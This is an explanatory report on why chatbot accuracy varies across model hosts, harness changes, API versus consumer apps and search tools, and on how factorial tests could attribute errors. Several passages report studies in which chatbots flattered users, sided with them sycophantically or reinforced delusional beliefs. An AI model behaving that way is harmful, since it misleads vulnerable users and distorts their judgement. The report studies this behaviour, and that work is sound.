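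Users can remove much of this context. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, a temporary chat uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins (connections to other services) unless the user turns personalisation on at the start. A user who suspects that memory caused a wrong answer can repeat the question in a temporary chat. One repetition is weak evidence because answers vary by chance, and even a lasting difference could come from the custom instructions or a plugin. In a project with project-only memory, the model can use past chats only from that project. Changes to this setting can take a few hours to take effect, so an immediate test may still include the old memories.

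### Different hosts for the same weights

Some companies publish their models' weights, and other companies run these models and sell access to them. Answers from these hosts can differ for several reasons, even when the weights are the same.

- A host may store the weights with fewer digits, a method called quantization, to save memory and computation. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. The rounding shifts the probability of each token slightly, which matters most when two tokens are almost equally likely. If a model gives one surname 50.5% and another 49.5%, a small shift can reverse their order.
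- The host's software uses a template to turn the separate system, user and tool messages into one text. If it leaves out a marker that the model saw in training, the model may misread whose turn it is.
- The model writes a tool call as text, and the host has to recognise it and convert it into a structured request. If this fails, no search takes place.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, tests hosts for such differences. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that Moonshot's tool sends each host the same prompts and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025.

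| Service | Tool calls | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 1,958 |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,984 | 1,984 |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 |

Moonshot's two services differ by about 1% in the number of tool calls, while Fireworks made 13% fewer than Moonshot's main service. All of Fireworks' calls were valid, so checking only their format would have found no errors. The counts don't show whether the services called tools on the same prompts, so Moonshot calculates an F1 score, which is twice the number of prompts on which both services called a tool, divided by the sum of the two services' counts. Even if Fireworks called tools only on prompts where Moonshot's main service did, its score could not exceed 2 × 1,703/(1,703 + 1,958), or about 93%.

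This test measures tool calls. If the tool is a search engine, a model will answer more questions from memory on a host that triggers fewer calls, but the test doesn't measure whether those answers are true. The results do help interpret Kimi K2 Thinking's low score in Zhang and colleagues' test on news questions, where the model often wrote tool calls in the wrong format. Since the model wrote nearly two thousand valid calls on Moonshot's service, the harness or the host may have caused many of those failures.

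Even specialists find it difficult to run a model correctly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. On 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 tool calls with no format errors. The first results on vLLM were so much worse that the writer called them "broken".

Moonshot AI's later *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. Moonshot now enforces the right settings on its own service. It still found widespread differences between hosts, and built six checks to locate them. One uses competition mathematics problems with long solutions, because rounding errors and faults in stored intermediate results may not show up in short answers. The others cover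 settings, images, tool calls and programming, and Moonshot released every check except the programming one. None is a closed-book factual test, so a host could pass them all and still be slightly worse at recalling obscure names.

### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, complained in early 2026 that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

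| Change | Start | End | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after a long pause | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limits on answer length added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change, lowering the default reasoning effort to medium, deliberately, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had performed only slightly worse. Users could switch back, but most kept the default.

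The second was a bug. Anthropic wanted the harness to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to avoid processing it again. Instead, the harness deleted it on every later turn. The context still contained the model's past actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them, so the model repeated itself and made odd tool calls. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

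The new lines in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests found no harm. Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Such a drop is easy to miss. If a model solves about half of its tasks and the drop is three percentage points, a tester needs roughly 4,400 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming separate sets of tasks. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number, but a few hundred could easily still be too few. The three changes also reached different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback.

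According to an article published by O'Reilly, OpenAI provides no token probabilities for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never provided any. If outside developers had these probabilities, they could send the same prompt each week and notice a shift in them before it changed any answers. Instead, they have to compare finished answers, which vary even when the model and its setup stay the same.

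Anthropic's account concerns programming, and the company did not report how the changes affected factual answers. In other tests, lower effort reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy with search, and requests for brevity made many models worse at rejecting false claims. Anthropic's changes did not affect its API, so a developer who tested the same models there in March would have found nothing wrong.

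## The same model through an API and in a consumer app

Most published accuracy scores come from tests run through APIs, because a program can send thousands of questions that way, whereas consumer apps are designed for people to type them in. Anyone who uses such a score to judge the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini app assumes that the app is as accurate as the API.

### Seven systems tested both ways

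Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared app and API answers for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sent identical questions to each app and to the API model that seemed closest to it. For the apps, a program opened a new chat in a web browser, selected the model and typed the question. Once every app and API session was ready, the program submitted the question to all of them within seconds. The researchers repeated every question five times between 6 March and 24 May 2026.

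They turned off memory and chat history in the apps, and all tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't turn off web search in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt, in the app and through the API, with a request not to use it.

The questions came from nine tests. Six cover general abilities such as school mathematics, science and common sense, and the researchers used a shortened set of 858 questions from these. The other three are AA-Omniscience, a test of social bias called BBQ, and a test of sycophancy called AITA. AITA uses posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each post has a second version with the roles reversed, and a model fails if it sides with the writer in both versions.

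The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the app on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points. All seven systems did better overall through the API. The API scored higher in 52 of the 63 combinations of system and test, the app scored higher in seven, and the two tied in four.

AITA accounts for about a third of the average gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of AITA pairs through the API and 44.2% in the app, a difference of 28.4 points. The average gap over the other eight tests is about 2.3 points, so the average over all nine overstates the difference in facts and reasoning.

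The largest gap on any other test was for GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where a model picks which of two words fits a blank in a sentence. It scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app. In a single run, the gap typically differed from its 19-point average by about 11 points, based on a standard error of 4.9 points over five runs. Random variation on the 133 questions would give only about 3 points, so the app probably worked differently in some runs, for example by reasoning less. Less reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.4 still scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning turned off.

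GPT-5.4 Thinking's average gap of about 5 points between the API and the app is similar in size to the difference between two model versions. Through the API, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 without reasoning differed by an average of 4.5 points, ignoring which scored higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that moving from the API to the app can lower scores as much as going back a version. But the older model scored higher on eight of the nine tests, so going back would usually have raised scores.

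The apps were also less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that two runs on the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the apps. These figures understate how much the answers varied, because two different wrong answers count as agreement.

### Results on the two factual tests

AA-Omniscience and TruthfulQA are the most directly relevant to false answers. TruthfulQA consists of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The first column of figures shows the average gap across all nine tests, and the other columns show the share of correct answers.

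| | Average API lead, nine tests | AA-Omniscience: API | AA-Omniscience: app | TruthfulQA: API | TruthfulQA: app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 points | 50.4% | 48.7% | 89.0% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 points | 58.0% | 55.4% | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 points | 14.1% | 11.6% | 92.2% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 points | 44.9% | 41.4% | 91.2% | 90.6% |
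| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 points | 55.6% | 49.9% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 points | 63.1% | 53.3% | 92.7% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 points | 63.2% | 61.5% | 92.5% | 90.8% |

On AA-Omniscience, the models scored an average of 3.9 points higher through the API than in the consumer app, though the differences for GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking were small enough to be due to chance. On TruthfulQA, the API's average lead was 2.9 points, mostly because of the two GPT models, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same in both.

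The apps could have scored lower on AA-Omniscience without giving fewer right answers, because Wang and colleagues left abstentions out of the denominator. They also counted partly correct answers as right. Suppose a model is asked 200 questions. Through the API, it abstains on 80 and gets 60 right and 60 wrong, for a score of 50%. In the app, it abstains on 60 and gets 64 right and 76 wrong, so it scores 45.7% despite giving four more right answers. The lower score does mean that users should trust an answer from the app a little less.

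Through the API, the fast and thinking versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored almost the same on AA-Omniscience, but in the app, the fast version was 8 points worse. An API test can therefore mislead someone choosing between the two settings in the app. The researchers matched the app's fast mode to the API's "low" thinking level. If the fast mode reasons less than that, part of the gap comes from the setting rather than the app.

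Only one pair of neighbours in the ranking swapped places on each of these two tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking with Gemini 3 Flash Fast on AA-Omniscience and Claude Haiku with Claude Sonnet on TruthfulQA. The ranking often changed on tests where all the systems had similar scores. On MMLU, a general knowledge test on which they scored roughly 92% to 96%, the correlation between the API ranking and the app ranking was only 0.11, where 1 means the same order. An API score can therefore show that Claude Haiku knows much less than Claude Opus, but not which of two systems with similar scores is better in its app.

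### Whether the system prompt explains the gap

The apps put a system prompt in front of each question, and the API requests had none. For five of the systems, Wang and colleagues repeated the API tests with system prompts that circulate publicly. These prompts may be incomplete or outdated, so the results don't show exactly what the apps' real prompts do.

The prompts lowered agreement between API runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the apps' 94.8%, but barely changed how far the API's accuracy scores were from the apps'. The average difference, ignoring direction, was 6.5 points without a prompt and 6.4 with one. The average scores in the paper's table give smaller differences, 3.8 points without a prompt and 4.2 with one, so the researchers must have calculated their figures in another way.

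However, the direction of the differences did change. In the same table, these five systems scored on average 3.4 points higher through the API than in the app without a prompt, but only about 0.5 points higher with one. The prompts lowered the average score about as much as the apps did, but often on different tests. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88.3% through the API, 63.0% with the prompt added and 91.3% in the app. A tester who compared only the overall averages would wrongly conclude that the prompt had reproduced the app's behavior.

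The effect on AA-Omniscience depended on the model's developer.

| Right answers on AA-Omniscience | API, no prompt | API, approximate prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 50.4% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 58.0% | 53.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 63.1% | 55.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.9% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 58.5% | 49.9% |

The prompts lowered the scores of the GPT and Gemini models, as their apps did. But the prompts raised the scores of both Claude models, which moved them further from the scores in the Claude apps. One possible reason is that Anthropic's prompt made Claude abstain on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, which raises a score that leaves out abstentions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

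They also varied the randomness of the API models' word choice and the amount of reasoning. Changing the randomness had no clear effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning had a clear effect in only one of eight comparisons, where GPT-5.4's HellaSwag scores differed by 2.2 points. But these experiments used only HellaSwag and BBQ, with three runs per setting. Because they left out both factual tests and WinoGrande, where GPT-5.4's gap was largest, reasoning settings could still explain some of the gaps.

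The model itself may also differ. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in an app, so the researchers matched apps and APIs by name and documentation. If an app used a different version, some of the gap comes from the model rather than the software around it. Chance differences between accounts seem a less likely cause, since three accounts per provider gave similar scores on BBQ. However, Claude Sonnet scored about 84% in the app in that check and 93.1% in the main test, a larger difference than most of the gaps between app and API.

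The study doesn't measure the products as people normally use them, because it turned off search or asked models not to use it. In ordinary use, an app can look up many of the facts that AA-Omniscience tests. Search could close the gap, or widen it if the app and the API find different pages. The safest conclusion is that, even without search, an API score can overstate or understate an app's score by a few points, and that outsiders can't yet tell why.

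### Gaps in both directions

Smaller comparisons suggest the API isn't always better. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which a user drifts into delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios. Two research assistants graded every reply for behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion, flattering the user or pushing back.

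GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT, but GPT-5 showed slightly more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT. OpenAI provides these API models so that developers can test what ChatGPT uses. An auditor who tested only through the API would have overstated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, a separate project ran the same 14 scenarios on GPT-5 through the API and found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October with the same model name, helpful behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by a similar factor. A gap between an app and an API can therefore come from testing them on different dates. The study had only 14 conversations per condition, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the direction of the large gaps is more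 reliable than their exact size.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found a similar change in the scores models gave a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the web score had fallen almost to zero. In one web response, the model gave 40 and then added a 0, so the low scores may reflect a fault rather than better judgement. In the same round, Gemini 3 Pro did better through the API, where it gave the claim 15, than on the web, where it gave about 36.

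Search adds another source of difference. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini 117 real questions about what to buy, three times each. They sent each question to the API less than a third of a second after capturing the app's answer. They measured the overlap between the websites shown with the two answers by dividing the number of shared sites by the number of distinct sites across both. If two answers each show three sites and share one, the overlap is one in five, or 20%.

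| Average overlap of websites shown | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| App compared with API | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| App compared with itself | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API compared with itself | 37.9% | 43.0% |

Readers need the bottom two rows to interpret the first. Even the same app showed mostly different sites when asked again, so some of the low overlap between app and API is normal. But that overlap was only about half as large as the overlap between two answers from the app. ChatGPT's app also showed more technology publications, while the API showed more manufacturers' own sites. For a question about whether a laptop runs hot, the manufacturer's page is probably less reliable than a technology publication.

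Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were true. They also declined to attribute the differences to the app or the API alone, because they couldn't confirm that both used the same model. They chose GPT-5.6 Luna for the API because ChatGPT gave that name when asked, and a model can be wrong about its own name.

*Challenges of Auditing* (2026) found the same pattern for health questions. GPT-5.4 cited similar numbers of pages in ChatGPT and through the API, but often cited different pages. Answers from GPT-5.3 also differed in clinical content, so one user might see medical information that another doesn't, even if neither answer contains a false statement.

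### What audits of public chatbots can attribute

Auditors ask a product questions and grade its answers without access to the software inside. This is the most direct way to find out how often users receive false answers. It's much less useful for finding the cause, because auditors don't see the system prompt or most of the search results.

In 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, gave AI search tools quotations from news articles and asked where each quotation came from. According to TechSpot, the tools were wrong 60% of the time overall. The researchers used only quotations for which Google listed the right article among its first three results, so the errors were not due to the articles being too hard to find on the web. The tools could still have failed to search, used a search engine that lacked the article, or misread what they found.

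Later the same year, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They concluded that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news in every language and on every platform. A problem this widespread could come from a weakness that all the models share, from their search tools, or from both, but not from one company's system prompt.

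The consumer organisation Which? compared two Google products, the AI Overviews in its search results and the Gemini app. AI Overviews did better on legal and health questions, and Gemini did better on money, consumer rights and travel. Two products from one company can therefore give different answers. The comparison doesn't show whether the model, the instructions or the search results caused the difference, since all three may differ between the products.

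Repeating the same questions every day can narrow down the cause. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact did this for ten weeks, putting 22 questions to several leading chatbots, and published the results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

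Asking each chatbot the same question every day for ten weeks gives about 70 answers per chatbot, which helps separate chance from a real change. If a chatbot has a 10% chance of getting the question wrong each day, it will give about seven wrong answers, scattered over the ten weeks. Seven wrong answers in a row would be very unlikely by chance, and would suggest that the company had changed something or that the chatbot kept finding the same bad page. Telling which explanation is right requires more evidence, such as the links shown with each answer or a dated announcement from the company.

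The errors about the United Kingdom also have more than one possible cause. The model may not have learned that the rules differ between, say, Scotland and England, or it may have learned this but lack the user's location, which the harness could supply. If adding "I live in Scotland" to the same question produces the right answer, the missing location was probably the problem.

Full Fact had already found in August that several models repeated misinformation about fake content and false claims, both before and after it published its own articles on them (Full Fact, 2026). The later errors show that a published correction helps only if the model searches, finds it and relies on it rather than the false claim.

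### A news test that used APIs

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent news test and provides stronger evidence about causes. The researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages from BBC articles published between 9 and 22 February 2026. They tested six models with web search on, mostly within a day of each article's publication. Among them, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Users should expect lower accuracy than this, because scores fell by 16 to 17 points on average when the researchers removed the answer options.

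Suzgun and colleagues describe this as a test of the chatbots that people use, but they sent the questions through APIs. They conclude from GPT-5's score that the most widely used chatbot is the least accurate of the leading models on new events. The result doesn't support this, because OpenAI had already made GPT-5.2 Instant the default for free users of ChatGPT by February 2026. Most of those users were therefore using a different model as well as a different harness.

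The researchers then sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the model had found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. In a Hindi question about Indian merchant sailors, for example, the BBC article gave their share of the world's seafaring workforce as 7%, but the model used the 10–12% given by English-language pages. Misreading the right page accounted for only 3.3% of the errors.

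Suzgun and colleagues warn against concluding from this that over 70% of the errors come from the search tool and not from the model, because the model writes the queries and chooses among the results. Their categories are also uncertain, since three language models assigned them and all three agreed in only 54.5% of cases.

Legal restrictions may also play a part. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude in none. The BBC tells automated programs not to collect its pages, and some companies probably obey this more strictly than others. If so, an audit based on BBC articles partly measures which companies have access to the BBC. The effect on accuracy may be small, because the models could often find the same facts elsewhere.

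Users can learn from audits of the answers alone which product to trust for which kind of question. But to attribute errors to one part of a product, a tester has to change that part and keep the rest the same.

### A test that varies model, prompt and tools

A factorial test does this for several parts at once by trying every combination. With two models, two system prompts, and search off or on, there are eight combinations. The table gives invented results for such a test. The first prompt has no instruction about uncertainty, and the second tells the model to say when it doesn't know.

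| Share of all questions answered wrongly (invented) | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, plain prompt | 40% | 12% |
| Model A, "say when you don't know" | 20% | 10% |
| Model B, plain prompt | 25% | 15% |
| Model B, "say when you don't know" | 22% | 14% |

With search off, the second prompt halves model A's errors, from 40% to 20%. With search on, it removes only 2 points, because most of the questions that model A would have guessed at now have an answer on a web page. When the effect of one part depends on another in this way, statisticians call it an interaction. Its size is the difference between two differences. If *E* is the share of wrong answers, the interaction between prompt and search is

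$$I = \bigl(E_{\text{new, on}} - E_{\text{new, off}}\bigr) - \bigl(E_{\text{plain, on}} - E_{\text{plain, off}}\bigr)$$

where "new" is the second prompt. For model A this is (10 − 20) − (12 − 40) = 18 points. The prompt and the search tool together remove 18 points fewer errors than their separate effects would suggest. For model B the interaction is only 2 points.

Because the prompt and search interact, the prompt's measured contribution depends on whether the operator adds it before or after search. Adding both lowers Model A's error rate by 30 points. If the operator adds the prompt first, it seems to remove 20 points and search 10. If search comes first, it seems to remove 28 points and the prompt 2. Testing each addition separately against the plain version would show reductions of 20 points for the prompt and 28 for search, a total of 48 points, even though only 40% of answers were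 wrong to begin with.

Which model is better also depends on the set-up. With the plain prompt, model B makes fewer errors than model A when search is off (25% against 40%), but more when search is on (15% against 12%). Their average error rates across all four set-ups differ by only 1.5 points, so the averages would be of almost no use to an operator choosing between them.

A real test would work roughly as follows:

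1. Choose questions of several kinds, including recent changes, settled facts and questions without a known answer.
2. Fix the model versions, the reasoning effort, the date given in the prompt and the number of searches allowed.
3. Run every question in all eight combinations, in random order and close together in time, and repeat each run.
4. Grade the answers without knowing which combination produced them, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.
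5. Save the full context of every answer, including the search results.

A tester who wants to explain a consumer app's answers can put the same questions to the app as a ninth set-up. If one of the eight API combinations gives the same answers question by question, its settings may be close to the app's. If none does, something else in the app probably affects its answers. Matching averages are not enough, as the results with approximate system prompts show.

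Suzgun and colleagues have run parts of such a test by turning search off for their English-language questions. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 out of 25 questions a day, so its accuracy fell 46 points, from about 97% to 51%. GPT-5's accuracy fell 31 points, which indicates a real interaction between model and search. The type of question also mattered, since GPT-5 lost only about 15 points on the Hindi questions. But each model used its own company's search tool, so the difference between Grok and GPT-5 could come from the models or the tools. Giving both models the same tool would separate these effects, although a substituted tool can itself make a model perform worse.

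Wang and colleagues' experiment with system prompts has the same limitation, because each company's models received a different prompt. The prompts raised Claude's scores on AA-Omniscience and lowered GPT's and Gemini's. To find out whether Claude responds differently to the same instructions, a tester would have to give Anthropic's prompt to a GPT model and OpenAI's prompt to Claude.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports tests of several models with reasoning, with web search and with curated evidence. The curated evidence was summaries of articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, supplied along with each claim. With these summaries, the best set-up scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, up from 0.27 without them. This is close to a best case for supplying documents, because a finished fact-check already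 contains the verdict. An operator whose documents only touch on a question would probably see a smaller gain.

Measuring an interaction also takes more questions than measuring an average effect. Suppose about 20% of answers are wrong, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. To measure a prompt's effect averaged across search off and search on, the tester needs to ask one model about 500 questions in each of the four combinations of prompt and search. Detecting a 5-point interaction between prompt and search takes about 2,000 per combination, because the calculation subtracts one uncertain difference from another. These numbers assume different questions for each combination, so a test that follows the steps above would usually need fewer.

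Outside researchers can run this test through an API, using their own prompts and tools, but they can't run it fully on the ChatGPT or Gemini apps because users can't replace the hidden system prompt or connect a different search engine. The companies can change each part separately and could publish the error rates for every combination without revealing the text of their prompts.
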